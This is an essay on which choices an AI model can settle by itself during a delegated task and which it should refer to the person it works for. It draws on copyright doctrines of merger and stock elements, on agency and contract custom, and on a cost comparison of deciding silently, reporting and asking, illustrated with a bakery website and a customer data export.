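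Suppose the AI never considers whether the bakery's customers should pay when they order or when they collect. On its first day, it picks an attractive shop template that supports only payment in advance. When it gets to the payment page a few days later, it has only one workable option.

The Federal Circuit dealt with a related problem in *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2014). Sun, a software company whose rights Oracle now owned, had created the programming language Java and many packages of ready-made code for it. For its Android system, Google copied 7,000 lines of declaring code from 37 of these packages. Declaring code names each function and specifies its inputs and outputs. Google wrote its own code to carry out the functions.

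The trial judge found merger because Java's rules required anyone who wanted the same function to write the same declaration. The Federal Circuit held that the judge should have counted the options Sun had when it created the packages. Sun could have called the function "Math.maximum" or "Arith.larger" instead of "Math.max", and programmers had to write "Math.max" only because Sun had chosen it. The court thought merger might still apply to three core packages if Sun's own options for writing them had been limited, but Google hadn't argued this. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google on fair use, without deciding whether copyright protected the code.

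By the same reasoning, an AI should count the options that were open when the principal gave it the task. At that point, customers could still have paid at either time, so the payment choice was not forced. The analogy is imperfect because Sun's choices constrained a different company, whereas the AI constrained itself. But that difference makes it more important to count the options early in delegation. Otherwise an AI could make almost any choice forced, even by accident, by first taking a step that rules out the alternatives.

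Counting this way shows that when the AI chose the template, it also chose when customers would pay, though it doesn't bring the lost option back. If another template would take an hour to install, the AI can easily reopen the question. If it has already built the whole site, it should explain what the template excludes and what a change would require, and let the owner decide. The AI would have done better to check what the template ruled out before installing it.

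An AI can ignore an alternative it rules out if its principal would regard the result as the same job either way. This answers the objection that nearly every step rules something out, so an AI that consulted its principal each time would never finish. For example, once an AI names a function, it has to use that name throughout the program, but the principal would regard the program as the same job under another name. The owner, however, might well see a site that takes payment on collection as a different job.

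### Facts that come to light midway

Lawyers also disagree about whether later events can cause merger. Simmons argues that they can't, because copyright begins when someone creates a work and the Copyright Office decides only once whether to register it. Samuelson argues that they can, and cites Lexmark, which put a small program in its toner cartridges so that its printers would reject other brands. A rival copied the program exactly. Lexmark could have written it differently, but the rival needed a program that would work with printers already in use, and the court found merger.

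Delegation needs parts of both views. Suppose the AI learns halfway through the job that the bakery's bank works with only one payment company. This was already true when the owner assigned the task, although neither of them knew it. Since *A* depends on the facts, not on anyone's beliefs, the choice was forced from the start, and early counting gives the right answer.

Now suppose the bank worked with two payment companies on Monday, but one closes on Wednesday. A later count is better here, because if the AI counts Monday's options, it will ask the owner to choose between two companies when only one is left.

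A combined rule defines *A*\* as the set of options that would be workable now if the AI's own earlier choices had not excluded any. A choice is forced when *A*\* has one member. The payment company that closed is not in *A*\*, because the AI had nothing to do with its closure. Payment on collection is still in *A*\*, because only the AI's template ruled it out. If the owner had approved the template knowing its limits, the restriction would be part of the instruction, and payment on collection would not be in *A*\* either.

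The cause of a constraint isn't always so clear. The second company might have accepted the bakery if the AI had applied on Monday, when it was working on the photographs. In a case like this, the AI should probably assume that it caused the problem and report it, because the owner can read a short explanation quickly.

New facts can also make the only remaining option unattractive. If the only payment company left takes a tenth of every sale, the owner may prefer not to sell online at all. The choice of company is forced, but the AI should still check with the owner before signing up.

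### When the manner is the goal

In *Morrissey*, the idea left hardly any choice of wording. Other tasks allow many wordings, but each would have a different effect. Suppose a company asks an AI to write a notice ending its contract with a supplier. "We are ending the contract because you broke it" may support a claim for damages, while "we have decided not to continue" may weaken one. The choice between "we end" and "we intend to end" could determine whether the contract is over.

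In this situation *A* may be very large, but for any *a* and *b* in it,

*a* ~ *b* only if *a* = *b*.

The company would consider two notices with different wording to be different results. The manner of the task has become part of its goal, so the choice of words returns to the principal, who may want a lawyer's advice. The AI can still help by drafting several versions and explaining how their effects might differ.

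An AI that mistook the notice for ordinary prose might replace the second "terminate" with "wind up" to avoid repetition, and the supplier's lawyers could then argue that the two expressions meant different things. The AI can check whether the exact wording matters by asking if a good paraphrase would do the same job. A paraphrase would work for most of the bakery's cake descriptions, but not for the notice, and perhaps not for a condolence letter.

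Sometimes someone else has already chosen the exact words. A standards organisation wrote a model building code, which the Texas towns of Anna and Savoy adopted as law. When Peter Veeck posted the code on his website, the organisation accused him of infringing its copyright. As Samuelson recounts, the court held that the words had merged with the law, because Veeck could not state the law in any other words. Simmons thinks courts should reach this result on public policy grounds, because nobody should own the law, and that merger is barely relevant.

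The case helps to separate publishing a code from drafting one, whichever ground is better in copyright. If a town asks an AI to publish its building code, the wording is a forced choice and the AI should copy every word. If the town asks for a draft of a new code, the council has to choose the words, because they will determine what people may build. The AI can still pick the typeface, unless the law prescribes it.

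## Stock elements and the choices custom settles

Even when a task can be done in several ways, people in the field may already have settled on one. Programmers don't have to put column names in the first row of a file, but most do, and whoever opens the file expects them there. Such customary choices correspond to the stock elements in copyright law, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*.

### From the theatre to the courtroom

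The phrase *scène à faire* means roughly "scene that must be done", and it seems to come from Francisque Sarcey, a nineteenth-century theatre critic. Thomasseau's *Scène à faire* (2008) gives Sarcey's definition as a scene that necessarily results from the characters' interests or passions. In one play that Sarcey admired, a shipowner discovers that a failing merchant is his father, which makes his rival in love his half-brother. Sarcey knew at once that the brothers would have a scene, although he had no idea what they would say. Thomasseau adds that the necessity comes more from the audience's expectation and curiosity than from real life, where people would often avoid such a meeting.

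Custom can settle that delegated work should include something without settling its content. People who shop for cakes online expect a price beside each one, but only the bakery's owner can set it. The owner has a reason to respect that expectation because these customers will be using the bakery's site.

Yankwich (1942) brought the phrase into American copyright law in *Cain v. Universal Pictures Co*. The novelist James M. Cain claimed that the film *When Tomorrow Comes* had copied a scene from his novel *Serenade*. In both, a couple shelter from a storm in a church, and the scenes share piano playing, prayer and hunger. Yankwich noted that people have always sought refuge in places of worship, so Cain could not claim that part. He called the smaller details "inherent in the situation itself", and said they would occur to any writer who put two people in a church during a big storm. He saw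 no other similarity between the film's chaste night in a choir loft and the novel's sensual scene before an altar, and Cain lost.

Yankwich called such incidents inevitable, which is too strong. Two people could easily wait out a storm in a church without playing the piano.

Kaufman (1980), in *Hoehling v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, used a looser standard. Hoehling had written a book arguing that a crewman sabotaged the *Hindenburg*, a German airship that burned in 1937. He sued over a later book and a film on the same subject. All three works had a scene of the crew drinking in a German beer hall before the voyage, and he also complained that they shared uses of "Heil Hitler" and the German national anthem. Kaufman held that nobody could own these elements because they were "indispensable, or at least standard, in the treatment of a given topic". An author could leave out the beer hall,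 but Kaufman thought it virtually impossible to write about a historical era without using some standard devices.

The greeting and the beer hall are probably standard for different reasons. Germans of the period actually said "Heil Hitler", whereas a beer hall is a convenient place for a storyteller to introduce a crew. Kaufman didn't separate these reasons. *Copyright's Public Reliance Interests* criticises judges and commentators for giving only cursory explanations of why certain elements count as standard, and proposes a theory based on the public's reliance on them. Reliance is a good reason to respect custom in delegation as well. For example, a customer who knows where online shops usually put the basket can order a cake without instructions.

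### External factors in programming

In *Altai*, Judge Walker applied the doctrine to software. He listed five external factors that often limit a programmer's choices. The factors appear below with examples from the bakery.

| External factor | Example | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware specifications | The shop's label printer accepts only narrow labels | Necessity |
| Compatibility with other programs | The accounting program reads one file format | Necessity |
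| Computer manufacturers' design standards | A phone maker recommends a minimum size for buttons | Custom, unless the maker enforces it |
| Demands of the industry | Cake shops describe sizes by the number of servings | Usually custom |
| Accepted programming practice | Programmers give variables descriptive names | Custom |

Walker could treat all five alike because any of them might explain why two programs resembled each other. One case he cited involved programs for the cotton trade, many of whose similarities came from how the cotton market worked. An AI has to separate necessity from custom, because the owner can reject a custom by saying so. The AI can provide sizes in centimetres if the owner wants them, but the printer can't take wider labels, whatever the owner asks for.

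### When silence counts as agreement

An AI delegated a task may follow an established convention without asking, because a principal who wanted something else would probably have said so.

Agency law comes closer to supplying that reason than copyright law, which deals with ownership. *Authority* is the power to act for a principal, whether the principal states it or the task implies it. According to *Farmers Nat'l Grain Corp. v. Young*, an agent has implied authority to conduct the principal's business "according to established usage and custom". Contract law treats silence similarly. *Usages And Customs As Terms Of Contract* explains that people in many kinds of business rarely write their customs into contracts but usually intend them as terms.

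A short calculation shows how much the AI can learn from silence. Let *p* be the chance, before the AI reads the instruction, that the principal wants to depart from the convention. Let *q* be the chance that a principal who wants a departure would mention it. If principals who are happy with the convention never mention it, then after silence the chance that the principal wants a departure is

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

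Suppose *p* is 20% and *q* is 90%. If the principal says nothing, the chance of a mistake falls from 20% to about 2.4%. But if the principal has never heard of the convention, *q* is close to zero and the chance stays at about 20%.

The rule therefore depends on three premises: the convention exists, it applies to this task, and the principal knows it or would accept it.

An AI can mistake a plausible guess for a convention. Suppose it leaves closed accounts out of the manager's export because "exports normally contain active customers". Some exports do, but others are for audits or for winning back former customers, and there may be no general practice.

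Judges can make the same mistake. In *Scènes à Faire*, Bishop (2025) found that over about a decade, federal courts had begun to dismiss copyright claims under the doctrine before discovery, when each side obtains evidence from the other. They did so partly because the Supreme Court had encouraged judges to use their experience and "common sense" when deciding whether to dismiss a case. The early dismissals left judges without a factual record of what was conventional in a genre, and Bishop warns that the ways they usually work around this gap risk bias and baseless decisions.

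Bishop suggests that courts reuse earlier findings about what is standard in a genre, with safeguards to keep the findings reliable. An organisation could similarly keep a list of conventions that its staff have confirmed, so the AI wouldn't have to establish each one again. Bishop expects reuse in court only to add to what everyone may use, but an organisation should also remove conventions that have gone out of date. Otherwise, the AI would keep gaining permission to make choices on weaker and weaker grounds.

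A convention may also be genuine but not apply to the task. *Scènes à Faire in Music Copyright Cases* (2022) explains that in the *Swirsky* case of 2004, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat a shared musical element as stock. The two songs belonged to different genres, and the court found the element only in those two songs. Similarly, online shops usually require a delivery address, but the bakery's customers collect their cakes, so an AI that copied the usual order form would make them give their home addresses for no reason.

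The premise that the principal knows the custom fails most often when people delegate because they don't know the field. *Usages And Customs As Terms Of Contract* gives the legal test as whether the parties knew the custom, or it was so well known that anyone in the business must have known it. A court can hold a careless trader to a custom the trader should have known, because the other side relied on it. An AI has less reason to hold a principal to a custom they didn't know, since it is trying to work out what the principal wants.

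That's why the rule also covers conventions the principal would accept. The bakery's owner has probably never heard of variable-naming conventions, but would be happy for the AI to follow them. But suppose online shops commonly share their customers' browsing data with advertising companies. An owner who didn't know this may never have thought to forbid it, and might be horrified to find out. The AI can reasonably follow a custom the owner doesn't know about when the owner would consider the job the same with or without it.

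Even when all three premises hold, the AI may know that following the custom would do harm in this case. *Duties And Liabilities Of An Agent To His Principal* gives the example of an agent who stores goods in a place the agent knows to be dangerous. The agent can't escape liability by pointing out that others usually store similar goods in similar places. Small shops often publish the owner's mobile number, but an AI that had read the bakery owner's emails about threatening calls should likewise leave the number off the site until it has asked the owner.

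### Whose custom counts

Customs often conflict, and contract law has a ranking for them. The Uniform Commercial Code is a set of model rules for business transactions that American states have adopted with some variations. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*. It distinguishes three kinds of practice:

- a *course of performance* is how the parties have behaved during the current deal
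- a *course of dealing* is how they behaved in earlier deals with each other
- a *usage of trade* is a practice so regular in a place, vocation or trade that people can justifiably expect it.

A court should first try to read the contract and all these practices as consistent. If it can't reasonably do so, the express terms take priority, followed by the course of performance, the course of dealing and the usage of trade.

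A similar ranking works for delegation. After any explicit instruction, the AI should look at

1. the principal's own past practice
2. the organisation's practice
3. the profession's practice
4. whatever is most frequent in the AI's training data.

The practices nearer the top are usually better evidence of what this principal wants. If the bakery's owner has always written prices as "$30", the AI should do the same even if most bakeries write "$30.00". The AI should also try to reconcile customs before choosing between them. It can write "$30" as the owner does and still put the price beneath the photograph, as other bakeries do.

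However, past practice is good evidence only if the principal was aware of it. A course of performance exists only if the other party knew what was happening, had a chance to object, and accepted it. So if an AI rounded the bakery's prices last month without telling the owner, it can't treat rounding as the owner's practice unless the owner noticed and accepted it.

An organisation's rules sometimes take priority over an individual's habits. A manager may routinely export home addresses even though company policy forbids it. Since the AI works for the company, the policy is an instruction from the principal and overrides anyone's habits. If the company has no such rule and merely tends to leave the addresses out, the manager's own practice is a better guide to what the manager expects from this export.

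Professional custom can also deserve more weight than its rank suggests. An owner who has always kept accounts in a personal notebook may ask an AI to prepare them for a bank. Lenders will expect an ordinary balance sheet, and the owner presumably wants them to understand it. The ranking applies best to choices that affect only the principal. When the result is for someone else, the AI should consider which custom that person will rely on.

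### Frequent choices and the AI's own defaults

Training data comes last because a frequent choice isn't necessarily a convention. Under the New York code, a practice must be regular enough to "justify an expectation" that people will follow it, and anyone relying on it must prove it as a fact. If half of all bakery websites had the same stock photograph of a cupcake, customers still wouldn't expect it on the next one, or be confused or disappointed if it were missing.

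Frequency also depends on whose work is in the data. If the data contains far more American text than British text, it will have more dates with the month first, but a reader in Leeds will still expect the day first. A practice can also be rare in the data and still be a firm convention. A small court may require every lawyer to number paragraphs in an unusual way, and there may be only a few hundred public examples. A better test than counting is whether a departure would surprise a competent person in this setting or make extra work for them.

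A convention is different from a *default*, the option an AI tends to pick when it has no reason to choose another. Suppose an AI gives most of the shops it works for a cream background and a large heading in an old-fashioned typeface. The design may be good, but the AI can't justify it as customary if the pattern comes from the AI's own habits.

Widely used AI systems make this distinction harder to apply. If thousands of shops accept the cream background, it becomes common on the web, and later models may learn from those pages that shops have cream backgrounds. AI prose may converge in a similar way. The AI would then be treating earlier models' unexamined choices as evidence of what people want. When it suspects this, it can look for evidence from before AI systems were in common use, or from people who chose the option deliberately. If it finds none, it should treat the choice as open.

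Defaults can still become conventions. If customers get used to an AI's layout and find other shops harder to use, their expectation is real, wherever it came from. But when the AI first chooses the layout, it has no reason to think that the principal has already agreed to it.

Genuine conventions can also add up to something the principal doesn't want. Kaufman warned that judges who set aside stock elements one at a time might "lose sight of the forest for the trees" and miss the wholesale copying of a work. An AI could make the opposite mistake by choosing the usual layout, photographs and welcoming sentence. The bakery's owner would accept each of these, but together they might make the site look like every other bakery's. The AI should therefore apply the same-job test to the finished site as well as to each part.

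### A date and a cancellation clause

Suppose the company that wants the export button has offices in London and New York, and each customer record includes the date the customer joined. The date 04/03/2026 means 4 March in London and 3 April in New York. Each office has an established convention, so the AI can't justify its choice of date format just by showing that a convention exists.

A mistake in the date order would be easy to miss. If the day is 12 or lower, swapping the day and month still gives a valid date. This is true of 144 dates a year (12 × 12), but in 12 of them, such as 5 May, the day and month are the same number, so the order makes no difference. The other 132 dates, about 36% of an ordinary year, would look valid but mean something else in the other office. A programmer who tested the export only with 4 March might not notice the mistake.

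If the London manager has always used day-first dates and only the London office will open the file, the AI should follow that practice. If the New York office will open it too, the manager's habit is a poor guide. Under the New York code, the custom of the place where part of a contract will be carried out can govern that part. By the same reasoning, the AI could show each office dates in its own format on screen. In a shared file it could write "4 March 2026", which both offices will understand. This departs slightly from both customs, but the manager would almost certainly regard it as the same job. If the accounting program accepts only one format, the AI has to use that format.

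A standard contract clause is harder because following the custom may cost the principal money. Suppose the bakery is in New York and its owner asks an AI to draft a contract with a hotel that will buy cakes every week. Most such contracts in the area let the hotel cancel an order without paying until the evening before delivery, by which time the bakery will already have made the cakes. The convention applies to this deal, but it may be common only because hotels have more bargaining power and usually write the contracts. A new owner may not know about it.

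The AI therefore shouldn't include the clause without telling the owner. If the contract left out cancellation, the hotel could still argue in a dispute that the usual terms applied, because under the New York code a trade usage can supplement what the parties wrote. To avoid those terms, the owner would need an express term that clearly differs from them, such as a requirement for three days' notice.

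The hotel might refuse that term, and the owner might prefer the usual clause to no contract. Each version favours one side, so the owner has to choose. The AI can help by explaining that the clause is common but favours the hotel, and by saying how much a late cancellation would cost the bakery.

### Who a customary form leaves out

The hotel's clause harms the principal, so the AI can catch it by checking the rule's premises. Those premises offer much less protection to other people. Suppose the bakery's order form requires customers to choose a title from "Mr", "Mrs", "Miss" and "Ms". Such lists are common, and the owner has seen dozens and wouldn't object. All three premises hold, so the AI may copy the list without asking. But a customer who uses none of these titles has to give a false answer or buy a cake elsewhere.

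Critics of the custom rule could fairly say that it lets an AI make a substantive choice about who can use a service as if it were routine. The owner never decided to exclude anyone, and earlier designers may not have either, since each could have copied the list from someone else. Because the rule depends only on what the principal knows or would accept, the customers it affects have no say.

The AI can follow the custom and still disclose what it does. It might tell the owner, "The form requires a title and offers four. Customers who use another title, or none, can't place an order. I can make the question optional." This tells the owner about a choice that nobody had noticed, and the owner can reverse it in a few seconds. Contract law uses notice for a related purpose. Under the code that the New York State Senate publishes, a party offering evidence of a trade usage in court must first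 give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise.

The AI should mention the problem before the form goes live, because the owner can't recover the orders of customers who gave up.

The AI can disclose an exclusion only if it notices it, and the options on a familiar form are easy to overlook. It can look for exclusions by imagining different customers filling in each required field and asking whether any of them would have no truthful answer. It doesn't need to report every convention it follows, which would take up too much of the owner's attention. It needs to mention a customary list of options if the list prevents someone from placing an order, but it rarely needs to mention a customary typeface unless the typeface makes the page hard to read.

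The owner may read the note and decide to keep the list as it is. A person who can answer for that decision has then made it. Disclosure doesn't make the decision fair to the customers, though, and where discrimination law applies, the law may forbid it.

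## When to ask about the choices left over

Once an AI has dealt with forced and customary choices, it still has to decide what to do about the open ones.

### The sorting procedure

The rules for necessity and custom fit into one procedure. At the start of a task, and again whenever a new choice comes up, the AI should

1. list the choice points at each level of abstraction, from the purpose of the task down to its details
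2. remove the choices that the instruction settles, and leave to the principal any that the principal has reserved
3. remove the forced choices, where only one option would work and the principal would rather have it than leave the task undone
4. remove the customary choices, where a convention exists, applies to the task, and is one the principal knows or would accept
5. examine the open choices that remain.

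Most of this follows Judge Walker's method in *Altai*, up to his last step, the comparison with the other program. In the opinion, reproduced by Digital Law Online, he called the expression left after the earlier filtering "the golden nugget". In the last step, the court checks whether the defendant copied any of it and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's whole program.

An AI has nothing to compare, because the export button doesn't exist yet and nobody has alleged copying. In a lawsuit, the expression left after filtering belongs to the plaintiff, whereas an open choice doesn't clearly belong to either the principal or the AI. Walker's concern with importance is still useful, because the AI needs to know whether enough depends on each open choice to justify taking up the principal's time. It can find out by comparing the drawbacks of deciding silently, deciding and reporting,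 and asking.

### What each option costs

Suppose the AI picks the option that it thinks the principal would most likely want. Let

- *p* be the chance that it picks wrongly
- *L* be the loss from a wrong choice that the AI doesn't report
- *L*′ be the loss from a wrong choice that it does report
- *c* be the cost of a question
- *d* be the cost of a report.

*L*′ is usually smaller than *L*, because a principal who reads the report can correct the mistake early. If the principal always answers a question correctly, the expected costs are

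| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Decide silently | *pL* |
| Decide and report | *d* + *pL*′ |
| Ask | *c* |

The AI should take the option with the lowest total expected loss. A report is better than silence when *d* < *p*(*L* − *L*′), that is, when the loss from making the report is smaller than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

For example, suppose the AI leaves closed accounts out of the export and thinks there is a 30% chance that the manager wants them. If the manager does want them, fixing the omission will take 60 minutes if it is discovered after staff have used the file, but only 10 if the AI mentions it in a note. A note takes one minute of the manager's time, and a question takes five, including the interruption. The expected time is then 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes if the AI says nothing, 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 if it leaves a note, and 5 if it asks, so it should leave a note.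 With these figures, the AI should say nothing only if the chance of a mistake is below 2%, and ask only if it is above 40%.

Now suppose the AI is 95% sure that every employee may press the button. If it is wrong, someone could copy customers' home addresses before the manager reads any note, so *L* and *L*′ are both 600 minutes. The expected loss is 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes if the AI stays silent, 31 if it reports, and still 5 if it asks, so it should ask.

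The AI should ask only about access, even though it is much surer about access than about closed accounts. It couldn't do this by asking whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level, because any level high enough to make it ask about access would also make it ask about closed accounts.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested confidence thresholds against a rule that takes the stakes into account. For each possible answer to a question, their agent estimates the value of the best action it could then take. It averages these values according to how likely the answers are, and subtracts the value of acting now:

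VoI(*q*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) *V*(*b<sub>y</sub>*) − *V*(*b*)

Here *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs *b*, and *b<sub>y</sub>* is what it would believe after hearing answer *y*. The agent asks a question only when the question's value is greater than *c*. When the answer would remove any chance of a mistake, that value is exactly *pL*, so the simple comparison of *pL* with *c* is a special case.

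In one test, the agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. When the penalty for asking a question was small, the rule scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. Across all the tasks, the rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the stakes as numbers, while an AI working for a manager has to estimate them.

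*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work on the value of information by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) also has an agent ask only when asking is worth more than acting immediately. Both this rule and the one Dong and colleagues tested compare just two options, asking and acting, and leave out acting and reporting, which was the best way to handle the closed accounts.

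People seem to consider the same factors, though they may give too little weight to the stakes. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 people to imagine receiving requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" and rate how likely they were to act or ask. The rating for asking was about 20 points out of 100 higher with two cabinets than with one, and a third cabinet made no clear difference. Making a mistake more serious, for example by having participants imagine breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points. The situations were imagined, but the results suggest that an AI shouldn't simply copy how often people ask.

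### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the principal can answer, answers correctly and reads reports.

If the principal may be unable to answer, let *a* be the chance of a useful reply. Without one, the AI has to fall back on the cheaper of the other two options, so a question costs

*c* + (1 − *a*) × min(*pL*, *d* + *pL*′).

For access, this is 5 + 30(1 − *a*), and asking is worthwhile if *a* is above one in six. For the tone of an essay, *a* may be close to zero, and the AI would do better to show the writer two drafts than to ask.

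Asking can be worse than not asking. If the manager answers wrongly with probability *e* and the AI obeys, asking about access loses an average of 5 + 600*e* minutes. At *e* = 5%, that is 35 minutes, more than the 30 lost by not asking. A hurried manager could easily be wrong that often about a vague question such as "What permissions should it have?", but would be less likely to misunderstand "Should all 200 employees be able to download customers' home addresses?"

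*CAPTURE* (2026) models a question in a similar way, with a fixed cost and a fixed chance of a wrong answer. It points out that an agent can make fewer mistakes by combining the answer with its other evidence than by relying on the answer alone. So if the manager says everyone may use the button, but the AI has found a policy restricting customer data to the sales team, the AI should mention the policy before going ahead.

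Reports fail when nobody reads them. If the manager reads a report with probability *r*, its cost becomes

*d* + *p*(*rL*′ + (1 − *r*)*L*).

For the closed accounts, if the manager reads half of all reports, reporting takes 11.5 minutes instead of 4, so asking is better. Reporting takes less time than asking only if the manager reads at least 93% of reports.

Even a principal who reads the report may not catch the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, had 12 people check an agent's answers to factual questions. Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 73% with the agent's ordinary log. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. One participant felt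 the results were correct because the assumptions made sense. The study was small, and participants checked facts for tasks they hadn't set. Three said they would have changed some of the assumptions, so reports may work better for checking preferences than facts.

Agents can also report too many assumptions. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), agents turned engineering briefs into specifications. In one condition, their notes mentioned an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of the 41 right ones. Someone who followed up every such note would find an error about one time in five.

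Finally, the AI can't decide whether to ask about a choice it never noticed. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three AI research agents. The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they tended to state an assumption and carry on. In three of four conditions, the answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others. This is weak evidence against reporting assumptions, because the agents may have noticed mainly the larger gaps, and nobody could correct an assumption before the researchers scored the answer.

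Models also differ in how often they state their assumptions. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on everyday tasks. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often filled gaps without saying so. If a model doesn't say that its travel plan assumes a car, a traveller without one might book a hotel before discovering that the plan involves driving.

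### Searching first, and sharing one person's attention

Sometimes the AI can find the answer without asking. The manager's old emails might show who normally works with customer lists. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, include this option in a model of several agents that share one person. Let *h* be the chance that the records contain the answer, and *s* the chance that a single search finds it if it's there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

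*hs*(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *h* + *h*(1 − *s*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

If *h* is 60% and *s* is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point, asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because the person can reply while it works. When several agents are waiting, the best question to answer first depends on all of them, so scoring each agent's question separately can't always give the right order. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut the average cost in the model by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The model assumes that every answer is correct.

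### The customer export in full

The manager asked the AI to "add a button that exports our customer list as a file". Suppose the London and New York offices will both use the file, and the AI has searched for a policy on customer data and found none. Losses are measured in minutes of the manager's time and are based on invented estimates.

| Choice point | How the AI sorts it | Silence | Report | Question | What the AI does |
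|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | Customary: the project has a naming style | – | – | – | Decides silently |
| File encoding | Customary: most software uses the UTF-8 standard | – | – | – | Decides silently |
| Compatibility with existing code | Forced: the button must work inside the present application | – | – | – | Decides silently |
| Date format | Open: the offices' customs conflict | 0 | 1 | 5 | Decides silently |
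| Columns | Open | 9 | 2.5 | 5 | Reports |
| Deleted customers | Open | 18 | 4 | 5 | Reports |
| Personal data | Open | 60 | 51 | 5 | Asks |
| Access rights | Open | 30 | 31 | 5 | Asks |

The encoding determines how the file stores letters, and a mismatch can turn "Zoë" into nonsense. The date format is open because neither office's custom covers a shared file, but "4 March 2026" works for both offices, so a wrong choice is very unlikely. The AI has a 30% chance of choosing the columns badly, which would waste 30 minutes without a note and 5 with one. The deleted customers are the closed accounts, which the database keeps but marks as deleted.

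In the row for personal data, the AI would include home addresses, with a 20% chance that this is the wrong choice. Removing them later would take 300 minutes, or 250 with a report, because staff may already have made copies. These figures cover only the manager's time, so the loss would be greater if customers came to harm.

If the AI follows the last column, the expected time lost is 16.5 minutes, compared with 40 minutes if it asks about all eight choices and 117 if it settles them all silently.

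Rough estimates of these numbers are usually enough, even if an AI can't know them exactly. Asking about addresses remains the best option unless the chance of a mistake is below about 1.7%. For the deleted customers, reporting and asking differ by only a minute, so it hardly matters which the AI chooses. Overconfidence is more dangerous, because an AI that put the chance of a mistake about addresses at 1% when it was really 20% would say nothing.

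The AI can also make a wrong guess less harmful by picking a safer option instead of the most likely one. Suppose it lets only the manager press the button. There may be a 70% chance that this is too strict, but a colleague who needs access can ask for it. If a note explains how to add people, the mistake takes about 3 minutes to fix, so the expected total is 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 minutes, which is less than a question would take. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent did the opposite. Its user wanted to share notes with a near stranger, and the agent left the setting on "Full Access".

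Choosing the safe option doesn't always take less time than asking. If the AI left out the addresses, there might be a 50% chance that the manager wanted them for a mailing, and adding them later would take 10 minutes even with a note, so the AI should still ask. It can send this one question at the start and build the rest of the export while it waits. Its final note would then cover the columns, the deleted customers and the restricted access.

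### Training an agent to judge what a question is worth

AI agents are still poor at choosing what to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, and more than half were about something the user had already stated.

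In October 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, described a way to train an agent to judge when a question is worthwhile. Their method measures the value of a question instead of having the agent estimate *p* and *L*. During training, they stop a task at some point and continue it several times with the same simulated user, whose goal stays the same. In some continuations the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it carries on as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in the average result:

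*g*(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*)

Here *h* is the conversation so far and *z* is the information the agent might request. *Q* is the expected result if the agent asks for *z* first, and *V* is the expected result if it carries on. The agent can still ask its own questions when it carries on, so *g* measures only what the extra question adds.

A small predictor, which Huang and colleagues call a controller, learns to estimate *g*. If the estimate is above zero, the agent asks the most valuable question. The agent also learns from the same runs, and the value of a question can change as the agent gets better at using the answer or at managing without it. The researchers therefore keep measuring the values and updating the controller throughout training.

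They compared CLEAT with 13 baselines, all using Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Some only changed the prompt, and others asked when a score for uncertainty or expected benefit passed a threshold. The rest trained the model on demonstrations, on task results, or to seek informative answers. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten settings. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best baseline and 26.7% for the untrained model. It correctly chose whether to ask about vague instructions or go ahead with complete ones 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best baseline. Other gains were small, such as 24.9% against 24.2% on a customer-service test for a telecoms company, a difference within the variation between training runs.

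Huang and colleagues also tested whether it is enough for a question to be informative. If two flights are with the same airline but arrive at different times, asking which airline the user prefers reveals something about the user but doesn't help choose between them. When the researchers steered training towards questions that revealed the most about the user's goal, success on airline customer service tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%.

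CLEAT doesn't yet solve the manager's problem. Huang and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question to zero unless the benchmark specified one, so the agent may ask a question that takes the manager five minutes and saves only one. The agent also can't act and then report what it did. The users were simulated, and the method would be hard to use with real people because it repeats the same conversation with the same person several times. But a developer could use similar measurements to estimate how much a question helps, then subtract a penalty for the principal's time.

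### Choices the principal has a right to make

Suppose the bakery's owner asks an AI to add a web page about a charity the bakery will support. The AI has read ten years of the bakery's accounts and can predict which charity the owner would pick. Since *p* is close to zero, so is the expected loss from deciding without asking. But the owner may reasonably feel that this choice wasn't the AI's to make, even if it picked the right charity.

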